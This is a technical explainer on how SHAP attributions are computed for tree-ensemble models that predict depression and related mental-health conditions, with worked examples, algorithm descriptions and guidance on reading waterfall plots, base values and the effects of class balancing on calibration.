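# What SHAP attributions can and cannot tell clinicians about machine-learning predictions of mental-health conditions

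## What is SHAP, and which mental-health predictions is it used to explain?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It assigns each input a positive or negative number, and these numbers add up to the difference between the prediction for one person and the model's average prediction. Mental-health researchers use it mostly on models that predict depression, either at the time of measurement or years ahead. They also use it on models that predict stress, depression after childbirth, and mood symptoms in bipolar disorder.

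Few explanation methods are used as often as SHAP in this field. Trelles, Fontaines Ruiz and Ponce Rojo (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models*, found that 70% of 20 studies of depression detection used SHAP. In the scoping review *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (2026), 21 of the 22 studies that applied an explanation method used SHAP.

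### From a patient's answers to a list of contributions

Anna is an invented 61-year-old patient. In a health survey, she reports that she sleeps five hours a night, has bodily pain, is dissatisfied with her life and has a fairly high household income. Each answer is a feature, meaning an input to the model.

The model also needs something to predict, called the label. Suppose everyone in the survey fills in a depression questionnaire two years later. Those who score at or above a cut-off are labelled "depressed" and everyone else "not depressed". During training, an algorithm uses the records of thousands of people whose labels are already known, and adjusts the model until its predictions fit those labels reasonably well. The finished model then uses Anna's features to predict a risk of 41%.

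On its own, that figure gives her doctor little to work with. SHAP starts from the base value, the model's average prediction over a reference group, which in this example is 24%. It then accounts for the remaining 17 percentage points: +8 for low life satisfaction, +7 for short sleep, +5 for pain and −3 for income. (Many tree-based models do their adding on another scale, the log-odds, so real SHAP output often looks less friendly than this.)

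Any ranking of "risk factors for depression" depends on whether the model learned to predict a questionnaire cut-off or a clinical diagnosis. A questionnaire cut-off is based on what people report about their recent mood, and it groups someone one point below the line with someone who has no symptoms at all. A clinical diagnosis depends on a clinician's judgement and on whether the person saw a clinician. *What machine learning teaches us about depression prediction across the life course* (Geurgas, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tried both kinds of label on a US survey that followed adolescents for 20 years. Self-perception and physical health were the key predictors of self-reported symptoms, whereas trauma and life-changing events mattered more for clinical depression.

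### Decision trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person sleeps less than six hours and, if so, whether she reports pain. Each chain of answers ends in a leaf, which holds a prediction the algorithm computed from the training cases that reached it. A single small tree needs no separate explanation method because, as the review *Decision trees* (2023) points out, its path reads as a rule of the form "this decision, because this condition held".

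Single trees tend to predict poorly, so researchers combine many of them into a tree ensemble. A random forest grows each tree on a random sample of the data, uses only a random subset of features at each question, and averages the trees' outputs. Boosting grows the trees one after another, fits each new tree to the earlier ones' remaining errors, and adds up their outputs. XGBoost and LightGBM are two widely used programs for boosting.

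An ensemble of 1,000 trees is harder to interpret than a single tree because it sends Anna down 1,000 different paths. Sleep appears in many of them with different thresholds, and it may raise her predicted risk in one tree and lower it in another, depending on the earlier questions. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) therefore describe reporting the decision path as unhelpful for models with many trees in *Explainable AI for Trees*.

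The usual reason for accepting this is accuracy. Lundberg and colleagues found that boosted trees performed better than both linear models and neural networks on three medical datasets. For depression, the gain looks small. Geurgas and colleagues found that XGBoost's AUC (defined below) was 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. Trelles and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in performance between the types of algorithm they compared, and attribute XGBoost's popularity partly to its reputation.

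Tree ensembles no longer lead on tabular data in general, either. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the top ten methods on the TabArena benchmark are all either foundation models for tabular data or automated systems that select and tune models. The accuracy of tree ensembles matters to the argument for SHAP because a logistic regression has coefficients that a reader can inspect directly. Where the regression predicts nearly as well, researchers who choose a tree ensemble make their model harder to interpret and then use SHAP to solve that problem.

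### How researchers judge the predictions

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, misleads when the condition is rare. In *Using Wearable Device and Machine Learning to Predict Mood Symptoms*, Wu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained one model for manic symptoms that was right 94% of the time but identified only 8% of the cases with symptoms.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that problem. It is the probability that the model assigns a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

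A model can rank people well by risk and still get every person's risk wrong. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk will turn out to have the condition. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) names calibration as one of three aspects of performance that medical studies should focus on, because poor calibration can lead to systematic over- or undertreatment. Calibration also matters for interpreting SHAP, because the contributions add up to the predicted risk whether or not that risk is correct.

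Cross-validation estimates how a model would perform on new cases without collecting any. Researchers divide the data into, say, five parts, train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Because all five parts come from the same dataset, the result gives little idea of how the model would perform in another clinic or country. Most of the studies that Trelles and colleagues reviewed relied on this kind of internal check, and almost none tested their models on outside data.

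### From game theory to software

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, traces it to a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Each player receives the average of what they add when joining every possible group of the other players. When the rule is used to explain a prediction, the features are the players and the prediction is the earnings.

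*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods share the same form, a starting value plus one number per feature. One of the six was LIME, which approximates a complex model with a simple one near a single case. They then proved that, given a rule for handling missing features, only Shapley values fit this form and have three properties they considered desirable, including that the starting value and the feature numbers add up exactly to the prediction.

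SHAP values were hard to compute because the number of possible groups of features doubles with each added feature, so 20 features make more than a million groups. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presented Tree SHAP, an algorithm that avoids this problem by using the structure of the trees. It could explain a prediction from 1,000 trees, each ten questions deep, over 100 features in 0.08 seconds. A 2019 preprint by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues extended the work under the name TreeExplainer, and a journal version followed in 2020. TreeExplainer was first demonstrated outside psychiatry, on three datasets concerning mortality, kidney disease and the length of hospital procedures.

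XGBoost and LightGBM both added the 2018 algorithm, so anyone who has trained a model with either library can produce SHAP explanations with very little extra work. This convenience probably explains much of SHAP's popularity.

### Survey studies

Most mental-health studies that use SHAP on tree ensembles use one of two kinds of data. The first is survey data, with one record per person or visit and features such as age, income, education, health and self-rated sleep.

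*A machine learning-based depression risk prediction model* (Xia, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is a typical case. The researchers used data from the China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study, a national survey of residents aged 45 and over. They selected 2,331 people who scored below 10 on the CES-D-10, a ten-item depression questionnaire, in 2018, and predicted who would score 10 or more in 2020, as 563 (24%) did. They used a statistical method to cut 26 candidate features to 12, then compared six algorithms. XGBoost had the highest test AUC, at 0.774, compared with 0.752 for logistic regression.

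When the 12 features are ranked by the average size of their SHAP values, cognitive ability comes first, followed by total income, life satisfaction, sleep and pain. The discussion section lists age instead of pain among the leading influences, but age is not one of the 12 selected features, so the model cannot have used it.

A less visible problem affects the predictions themselves. Only a quarter of the participants became depressed, so the researchers balanced the groups with SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial cases by interpolating between real ones. Their counts indicate that they did this before separating the training data from the test data:

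| | People or records | Labelled depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Original cohort | 2,331 | 563 (24%) |
| After SMOTE | 3,457 | 1,689 (49%) |
| Test set | 1,037 | 506 (49%) |

So the test set very likely contains synthetic records, some of them interpolated from people in the training set, and the AUC of 0.774 may overstate the model's performance. The balancing also changes the baseline for SHAP values, which is the model's average prediction. A model trained on data in which half the people are depressed will predict an average risk of around one half, twice the real rate in the cohort. An explanation for someone like Anna would then start from roughly 49% instead of 24%, and a clinician couldn't tell from the plot that the baseline was wrong. Checking calibration would reveal the problem, but the researchers don't list it among their measures.

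### Sensing studies

The second kind of study collects data from phones and wearable devices. Each person contributes many records, often one a day, and the features describe behaviour and physiology, such as steps, hours asleep, heart rate and phone calls. The labels still come largely from questionnaires. In *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction* (2025), a systematic review of work on depression severity, every study paired its passively collected data with self-reports.

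Wu and colleagues also predicted depressive symptoms, using Garmin watch data from 24 people with bipolar disorder followed for about six months on average. Participants rated their own symptoms once a week, and the researchers applied each score to the seven days it covered. A day counted as depressive if the score on the Beck Depression Inventory exceeded 13, a threshold for mild depression. XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.89 for depressive symptoms, and logistic regression reached 0.87. Resting heart rate ranked highest by SHAP, ahead of deep sleep, floors climbed, average heart rate and steps. In a single record shown as an example, a high resting heart rate raised the predicted probability and adequate sleep and activity lowered it, giving a final value of 0.23.

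Other sensing studies vary the population and the algorithm:

- *Detection of Depressive Symptoms in College Students Using Multimodal Passive Sensing Data* (2025) used LightGBM to sort students into two groups by their weekly score on the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire. Breathing rate during sleep was among the strongest predictors.
- *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (2026), a systematic review, describes random forests that used 18 days of Fitbit and phone data from 37 patients to predict mood episodes over the following three days.
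- *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* (2026), also a review, found three studies with SHAP explanations, including one on stress and one that fitted individualized random forests for postpartum depression.

### Why researchers add SHAP

The most common reason given for explaining mental-health predictions is that the models are "black boxes", and clinicians will not and should not act on a prediction whose basis they cannot see. Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025), in *From Explainability to Action*, argue that a clinician cannot take professional responsibility for a recommendation without knowing the reasoning behind it, and that patients will not trust one they cannot understand. *Explainable AI for Depression Detection and Severity Classification From Activity Data* (2025), a study of movement recordings, also links transparency to trust and accountability.

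A more technical reason is to check the model for errors. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, describe a risk model that had learned to treat asthma patients as at lower risk of complications because it did not account for the aggressive care they usually receive. An explanation showing that asthma lowers the predicted risk gives a clinician the chance to object. This seems the best-founded reason, since it requires SHAP only to describe the model.

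Researchers often present the contributions as a guide to treatment. Xia and colleagues suggest psychological support for patients with low life satisfaction, cognitive training for those with cognitive decline and sleep programmes for those with insomnia. They also expect SHAP to increase clinicians' trust in the model, though no clinicians took part in the study. The treatment suggestions need separate evidence that changing the feature would change the patient's risk. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that SHAP values reflect associations the model has learned, and that a feature with a large value may be a proxy for something nobody measured.

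Even some advocates of explanation doubt that SHAP's output suits clinical consultations. Kandala and colleagues say SHAP shows which features a model relied on, but they describe a SHAP plot handed to a psychiatrist in a 15-minute consultation as "just more data to interpret".

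## How is a SHAP value calculated from decision trees?

The SHAP value of short sleep measures how much a prediction changes when the patient's sleep becomes known. That change depends on what else is known about the patient. For example, short sleep may raise the predicted risk a lot in someone with low activity but only a little in someone who is active. The SHAP value is therefore the average change over every order in which the features could become known.

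### The Shapley formula

For a model with M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

- N is the set of all M features.
- S is any group of features that leaves out i, including the empty group. The Σ sign means that the formula adds up one term for every such group.
- v is the value function, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known.
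- The square bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i joins the group S.
- The fraction is the weight of that change. |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark is a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) explains the weight as the share of all feature orderings in which the members of S come first and feature i comes directly after them. For example, if the features are sleep, activity and pain, and feature i is sleep, there are six possible orderings. Sleep comes first in two of them, so the empty group has a weight of 1/3. It comes second once after activity and once after pain, so each of those groups has a weight of 1/6. It comes last in the remaining two, so the group of activity and pain has a weight of 1/3.

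The formula also applies outside machine learning, and only v depends on the model. A model's prediction depends on a full set of feature values, so researchers have to define what it predicts when some are unknown. Path-dependent, interventional and conditional SHAP use the same formula with different definitions of v.

### Which of its properties matter to a clinician?

Shapley proved that only this formula has the following four properties. Laberge and Pequignot illustrate them with a company that divides its profit into salaries.

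- The values sum to the total: the company pays out all of its profit.
- Symmetry: if two features change the prediction equally whenever they join the same group, they get equal values, like two equally productive employees.
- Zero for a player who adds nothing: if a feature never changes v in any group, its value is zero.
- Additivity: if someone works for two companies, their total salary is the sum of what they earn at each. For a model made of several trees, a feature's value is the sum of its values in the separate trees.

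(The names can mislead. In the documentation of the SHAP software, the "additivity" check tests whether the values sum to the model's output, which is the property at the top of this list.)

In a clinic, the most important property of SHAP values is that they add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value. A chart that shows five large contributions and a bar for "all other features" therefore accounts for that whole difference.

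SHAP guarantees a value of zero for a feature that never changes the value function, but a feature that the model does not use can still change it. Chen, Lundberg and Lee, in *Understanding Shapley value explanation algorithms for trees*, give an example in which conditional SHAP assigns an unused feature as much credit as a correlated feature that the model does use. A zero also doesn't prove that the model ignored the feature, since positive changes in some groups of features can cancel negative changes in others.

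When two features matter only in combination, the symmetry rule divides the credit equally between them. In their 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues tested whether people find this division natural. They showed 34 online participants a small tree in which fever and cough together raised a risk score from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60-point increase between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches SHAP. This is only modest support for the rule, because the test used one very simple tree and participants who weren't chosen for any expertise. A psychiatrist might have good reason to divide the credit differently, for instance if one of the two features was a symptom of the other.

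Additivity makes little difference to how anyone reads an explanation, but the fast algorithms depend on it.

### One tree worked by hand

Suppose an algorithm builds a single decision tree from data on 100 people. The tree first splits them by whether they sleep less than six hours. It then splits those who do into a low-activity group and a higher-activity group.

| Leaf | Training people | Output (log-odds) |
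|---|---|---|
| Under 6 hours, low activity | 30 | +2.0 |
| Under 6 hours, higher activity | 10 | 0.0 |
| 6 hours or more | 60 | −1.0 |

Ben, an invented patient, sleeps five hours and has low activity. He reaches the leaf with +2.0 log-odds, which is a probability of about 88%.

Path-dependent SHAP fills in unknown features with the numbers of training people that the tree has stored at each split. If the feature in a question is known, the calculation follows Ben's answer. If it is unknown, the calculation follows both branches and weights each by the share of training people who took it. With two features there are four groups to work out:

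- Nothing known: 40% of people sleep under six hours, and 75% of those have low activity. The result is 0.40 × (0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 0.0) + 0.60 × (−1.0) = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, which is the base value.
- Only sleep known: Ben takes the short-sleep branch, and his activity is unknown. The result is 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 0.0 = 1.5.
- Only activity known: his sleep is unknown, so the calculation follows both branches of the first question. On the short-sleep branch, his low activity leads to +2.0. The result is 0.40 × 2.0 + 0.60 × (−1.0) = 0.2.
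- Both known: 2.0.

Two features have only two possible orderings, and each counts for half:

| Order | Change when sleep becomes known | Change when activity becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep, then activity | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 | 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Activity, then sleep | 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 |
| Average | **1.65** | **0.35** |

Sleep gets 1.65 and activity gets 0.35. They sum to 2.0, the difference between Ben's prediction and the base value. (Interventional and conditional SHAP can divide the same 2.0 differently, because they use other numbers for the partly known cases.)

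The calculation treated the two features differently only because sleep is the tree's first question. When Ben's sleep was known, the calculation took his likely activity from the 40 short sleepers. When his activity was known, it took his likely sleep from all 100 people, even though people with low activity may well sleep less than others. A tree that started with activity would reverse this treatment, even if it made exactly the same prediction for everyone. This is why Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) warn in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that path-dependent SHAP can explain equivalent trees differently.

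It is also hard to say exactly what the path-dependent numbers estimate. In their 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues present them as estimates of the model's average output among people who share the known features, which is the conditional definition. Chen and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2018 paper, later describe them as a biased approximation of the interventional definition. I think it is safest to describe them literally, as averages weighted by the training counts in this tree.

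SHAP averages over both orders, whereas the Saabas method, an older shortcut for trees, uses only the order of the questions in the tree. For Ben, the Saabas method would give sleep 1.5 and activity 0.5. Lundberg and colleagues use two versions of the fever-and-cough tree to show how relying on one order can mislead. In the first version, the score is 80 for people with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The second version adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, and its first question is about cough instead of fever. Cough matters more in the second version, but its Saabas value falls from 40 to 25, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35. The SHAP software still offers the Saabas method as a fast approximation, with a warning that it gives too much weight to questions low in the tree.

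### How TreeSHAP avoids listing every group

Ben's tree had four groups of features, but a model with 100 features has about 10³⁰. TreeSHAP works through the leaves of the tree instead of listing every group, and gets the same answer.

Additivity allows this, because a tree's output is the sum of what its leaves contribute. Each leaf's share of v is its output multiplied by the training shares of the branches whose features are unknown. For the +2.0 leaf, that share is:

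- 2.0 × 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.6 with nothing known
- 2.0 × 0.75 = 1.5 with only sleep known
- 2.0 × 0.40 = 0.8 with only activity known
- 2.0 with both known

Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives SHAP values of ½ × (1.5 − 0.6) + ½ × (2.0 − 0.8) = 1.05 for sleep and ½ × (0.8 − 0.6) + ½ × (2.0 − 1.5) = 0.35 for activity.

The leaf for longer sleepers contributes −0.6 while Ben's sleep is unknown and nothing once it is known, because he can't reach that leaf. Sleep therefore gets another +0.6. Activity gets nothing from this leaf because the path to it includes no question about activity. The 0.0 leaf contributes nothing to either feature. The totals are 1.05 + 0.6 = 1.65 for sleep and 0.35 for activity, as before. More than a third of sleep's contribution comes from ruling out a low-risk leaf that Ben can't reach.

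Working leaf by leaf removes most of the groups, since only the features on the path to a leaf can matter there. But a path with ten different features still has 1,024 groups. The Shapley weight depends only on a group's size, so TreeSHAP keeps one running total for each size instead of handling every group separately. Ten features need only 11 totals, for sizes zero to ten.

The algorithm updates these totals as it moves down the tree. When a new feature appears on the path, the algorithm considers two cases for every existing group. If the feature stays unknown, the group keeps its size and its total is multiplied by the branch's training share. If the feature becomes known, the group grows by one and its total is multiplied by 1 if the patient's answer leads down this branch, or by 0 if it doesn't. At the leaf, the algorithm removes one feature at a time to recover the totals for the groups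 without it, then calculates what the feature adds to those groups. When the same feature appears twice on a path, as sleep might with thresholds of six and four hours, the algorithm merges the two questions so that the feature counts only once.

### From one tree to a thousand

Because SHAP values are additive, a feature's SHAP value in a boosted model is the sum of its values from the separate trees. The base values add up in the same way. If a second tree gave Ben +0.20 for sleep and +0.10 for pain, his totals would be +1.85 for sleep, +0.35 for activity and +0.10 for pain. For a random forest, the software averages the values instead of adding them.

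SHAP values are in the same units as the trees' output. According to the SHAP documentation, these are log-odds by default for XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers, and probabilities for random forests from scikit-learn, a common Python library.

TreeSHAP's running time for one patient grows in proportion to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in any tree and D is the greatest depth, meaning the most questions on any path. Depth is squared because each path contains up to D features, and each feature requires up to D updates. The direct method's running time is proportional to TL2^M, where M is the number of features. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features, TreeSHAP takes roughly 10⁸ elementary steps and the direct method takes roughly 10³⁶.

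Newer algorithms reduce the computing time for deep trees. Linear TreeSHAP, which *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) analyses, needs time proportional to LD per tree, but Wettenstein and colleagues report that it is prone to rounding errors. Their method, Quadrature-TreeSHAP, replaces the totals for each group size with a probability p that each of the other features is known. If Ben's activity is known with probability p, learning about his sleep changes the prediction by an average of 1.5 × (1 − p) + 1.8 × p, or 1.5 + 0.3p. Averaging this over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives 1.65, the same Shapley value as before.

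The expression is more complicated for larger trees, but Wettenstein and colleagues found that evaluating it at eight fixed values of p was enough to make the result as accurate as the computer's rounding allows. On 12 XGBoost benchmarks, their method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. The release notes for XGBoost 3.3.0 (June 17, 2026) list it as the library's new TreeSHAP implementation. Upgrading XGBoost shouldn't visibly change a patient's explanation, because the new algorithm calculates the same path-dependent values.

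### Comparing the patient with one person at a time

Interventional SHAP compares the patient with real people from the background data, one at a time, and averages the results. It doesn't use the training counts. Lundberg's group published the algorithm in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), and Laberge and Pequignot later fully proved that it works.

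Suppose the first background person sleeps eight hours and is active, so the tree gives her −1.0. The algorithm has to explain the gap of 3.0 between her prediction and Ben's. It treats a feature as known by using Ben's value and as unknown by using hers, which produces hybrids of the two people:

| Values taken from Ben | Hybrid person | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | Longer sleep, higher activity | −1.0 |
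| Sleep | Short sleep, higher activity | 0.0 |
| Activity | Longer sleep, low activity | −1.0 |
| Both | Short sleep, low activity | +2.0 |

Switching to Ben's sleep raises the prediction by 1.0 if it happens first and by 3.0 if it happens second, so sleep's SHAP value is the average, 2.0. Switching to his activity adds nothing if it happens first and 2.0 if it happens second, so activity's SHAP value is 1.0.

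The algorithm avoids building these hybrids by tracing both people through the tree at once. Where their answers agree, it follows one branch. Where they differ, it follows both and records whose value each branch requires. Only one combination of the two people's values can lead to each leaf it reaches, so a short formula replaces the list of groups. If n features on the path separate the two people, k of them must come from the patient, and the leaf's output is u, then each feature that must come from the patient gets +u × (k − 1)!(n − k)!/n!, and each one that must come from the background person gets −u × k!(n − k − 1)!/n!.

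For the +2.0 leaf, both values must come from Ben, so n = 2 and k = 2, and each feature gets 2.0 × ½ = 1.0. The −1.0 leaf requires the background person's sleep value, so n = 1 and k = 0, and sleep gets −(−1.0) × 1 = 1.0. The totals are again 2.0 for sleep and 1.0 for activity.

Suppose the background data also includes a second person, who sleeps five hours but is active. The tree's output for him is 0.0. He and Ben differ only in activity, so activity gets the full difference of 2.0 between their outputs. Averaging over both background people gives sleep 1.0 and activity 1.5, measured from a base value of −0.5. Activity now ranks above sleep, although Ben's data and the tree have not changed.

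Two background people are far too few for real use. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000, chosen at random, and each one added requires another walk through every tree. Chen and colleagues show that the running time is proportional to the number of trees, the number of background people and the number of nodes (questions and leaves) in each tree. Tree depth has no separate effect. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) describes later algorithms that save time by processing the tree and the background data in advance.

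By default, current versions of the SHAP software use the interventional algorithm if the researcher supplies background data and the path-dependent one otherwise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two give different attributions whenever features are correlated. To interpret a study's SHAP values, readers need to know which algorithm produced them, so it is not enough for a paper to report only that it used TreeSHAP.

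### SHAP interaction values

An ordinary SHAP value combines what a feature does by itself with its share of what it does together with other features. SHAP interaction values separate the two. For features i and j, the interaction value is

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{S} w(S)\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

Here S is any group of features that leaves out both i and j. Its weight w(S) is the ordinary Shapley weight, calculated for M − 1 features instead of M because i and j are treated as one.

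The bracket is the change from learning both features together minus the sum of the changes from learning each one alone. For Ben's path-dependent values, it is 2.0 − 1.5 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.3. The factor of ½ splits this equally between sleep and activity, so each gets 0.15. Subtracting this share from each SHAP value leaves the main effect, which is 1.65 − 0.15 = 1.5 for sleep and 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.2 for activity.

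The same tree gives quite different results for other patients:

| Patient | Prediction | SHAP: sleep | SHAP: activity | Main effect: sleep | Main effect: activity | Total interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sleep, low activity (Ben) | +2.0 | +1.65 | +0.35 | +1.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Short sleep, higher activity | 0.0 | +1.05 | −1.05 | +1.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Longer sleep, low activity | −1.0 | −1.10 | +0.10 | −1.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

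Short sleep has a SHAP value of +1.65 for Ben and +1.05 for the more active patient, although both gave the same answer to the sleep question. The main effect is +1.5 for both, so the whole difference comes from the interaction. The active patient's prediction equals the base value because two large contributions cancel, so a prediction at the base value doesn't mean that nothing about the patient stood out.

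The patient who sleeps longer gets +0.10 for low activity, even though the tree goes straight from the sleep question to a leaf without using activity. The credit comes from the ordering in which activity becomes known before sleep. While sleep is still unknown, it could be short, in which case low activity would affect the prediction. A clinician would therefore be wrong to read "+0.10 for low activity" as a step the tree took to reach this patient's prediction.

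The software returns a table with one row and one column per feature. The main effects are on the diagonal, the interactions are off it, and each row sums to that feature's ordinary SHAP value. Lundberg and colleagues calculate the table by running TreeSHAP twice for each feature, once with the feature fixed as known and once with it fixed as unknown, so the running time grows with the number of features. The size of the output is a bigger obstacle in a clinic, because a model with 12 features has 66 pairs, and each patient has a separate interaction value for every pair.

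## How should a clinician read SHAP numbers and plots?

Ben, the invented patient from the worked example, got a SHAP value of +1.65 for short sleep. Before drawing a clinical conclusion from such a number, a clinician has to find out what its unit is, who is in the reference group and how accurate the model is. SHAP plots are easy to misread on units and reference groups, and they don't show how accurate the model is.

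The SHAP software draws four common plots. The waterfall plot explains one patient's prediction, and the bar, beeswarm and dependence plots summarise many.

| Plot | A sentence it supports | A sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | "Short sleep raised the model's output for Ben more than low activity did." | "With one more hour of sleep, the model would give Ben a lower risk." |
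| Bar | "On average, sleep moved the predictions in this dataset further than activity did." | "Sleep has a larger effect on depression than activity." |
| Beeswarm | "Most people with low activity got a positive contribution for it." | "The red dots are the high-risk patients." |
| Dependence | "The contribution for age was mostly higher in older patients." | "The model would give this patient a higher risk if she were older." |

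### The waterfall plot

According to its documentation, SHAP's *waterfall plot* starts at the bottom with the base value. Each row then moves the output to the right (red) or left (blue) until it reaches the patient's prediction at the top. Grey text next to each feature name gives the patient's own value. SHAP sorts the rows by the size of their contribution and, by default, merges the smallest into one if there are more than ten. The row order does not show the order in which the trees test the features.

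The waterfall plot covers only the values this patient has, so it doesn't show how other values would change the prediction. The documentation's example is a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. One person's capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the prediction. A plot of many people shows that the model treats a small gain as worse than no gain, but a reader who saw only the waterfall plot might think that a smaller gain would lower the prediction further.

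### What +1.65 means as a percentage

For XGBoost classifiers, the horizontal axis is in log-odds by default. An output of zero means a probability of 50%, and a negative output means a lower one. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) shows a waterfall plot with a prediction of −6.75, or a probability of about 0.1%.

Adding 1.65 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 5.2, whatever the starting point. The change in the probability depends heavily on where the patient starts:

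| Risk before | Risk after adding 1.65 log-odds | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.9% | +33.9 |
| 24% | 62.2% | +38.2 |
| 5% | 21.5% | +16.5 |
| 1.8% | 8.7% | +6.9 |

Even within one patient's plot, a log-odds contribution has no fixed value in percentage points. Ben's predicted probability starts at 50%. If his low activity (+0.35) comes first, it adds 9 points, and short sleep then adds 29 to reach 88%. If short sleep comes first, it adds 34 points and low activity adds only 4.

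Relabeling the axis doesn't solve this. SHAP's force plot, which lays the contributions end to end along a line, has a "logit" setting that prints probabilities at the tick marks. The bars keep their log-odds lengths, so two bars of equal length can represent very different changes in percentage points. Researchers who want contributions in percentage points have to calculate them on the probability scale from the start. According to Seldon's *TreeSHAP* documentation, which covers another package built on SHAP, the interventional algorithm can do this for suitable models, but the path-dependent one can't.

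Even on the probability scale, it matters whether a change is absolute or relative. Padmanabhan and colleagues explain a heart-disease prediction whose contributions sum to −0.1915 and describe the risk as about 36% lower than the average patient's. These figures imply an average risk of about 53% and a predicted risk of about 34%. A reader who took "36% lower" to mean percentage points would get 16%.

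### The base value depends on the reference group

As the example with two background people showed, the reference group affects the contributions but not the prediction.

Suppose a clinic explains Ben's prediction with interventional SHAP, using the 100 people from the worked example as background data. Forty of them sleep under six hours, and 30 of those 40 have low activity. Suppose half of the other 60 also have low activity. A sleep clinic uses the same model but with its own patients as background data. All of them sleep under six hours, and three-quarters have low activity.

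| Reference group | Base value | Sleep | Activity | Ben's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 0.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Sleep clinic | +1.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +2.0 |

In the sleep clinic, Ben's short sleep gets a SHAP value of zero because everyone he is compared with also sleeps badly. The model still uses his sleep as before. The community row explains why his prediction is higher than an average resident's, and the clinic row explains why it is higher than an average patient's. Both are correct, but a doctor who expected one and got the other would misread the explanation. Seldon recommends trying several ways of choosing the background data before using the explanations in practice.

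Clinicians also shouldn't convert a base value in log-odds to a percentage and call the result the average risk. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, points out that the log-odds of an average probability can differ from the average log-odds. If half of the reference group has log-odds of 0 and the other half has log-odds of 4, the average is 2, which converts to 88%. But the two halves have risks of 50% and 98%, so their average risk is 74%.

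### What balancing the classes does

Training a model on roughly equal numbers of people with and without depression, as Xia and colleagues did, makes its predicted risks too high for the real population.

If balancing changed only the class proportions, a clinician can correct the predicted risk with simple arithmetic. Suppose the model gives a patient a risk of 88%, or odds of about 7.3 to 1, and the true prevalence is 5%. The odds of having the condition were 1 to 1 in the balanced data but are 5 to 95, or 0.053, in the population. Multiplying 7.3 by 0.053 gives odds of 0.39, which is a risk of about 28%.

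This correction subtracts 2.94 from everyone's output in log-odds. It lowers the base value and the prediction by that amount and leaves every contribution unchanged, as long as the reference group stays the same. Ben's sleep still gets +1.65, but it now raises his predicted probability from 5% to about 22% instead of from 50% to 84%. The corrected waterfall plot would look identical apart from the numbers on its axis.

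The correction applies to studies that randomly dropped people without the condition. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that it does not carry over to SMOTE, which creates artificial patients and so also changes the characteristics of the group with the condition.

Studies disagree about how much SMOTE distorts predicted risks. Across five public datasets, Liu found that it raised the calibration error, the average gap between predicted risks and observed rates, by only 0.009. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites a larger comparison, of ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients, in which resampling consistently worsened calibration without systematically improving the ranking of patients. *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction*, a SHAP study, reported a much larger effect. In a cohort where 11.4% of patients had the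 disease, SMOTE raised XGBoost's calibration error from 0.030 to 0.129 and its Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, from 0.080 to 0.112. That Brier score is worse than the roughly 0.10 that would result from giving every patient a risk of 11.4%.

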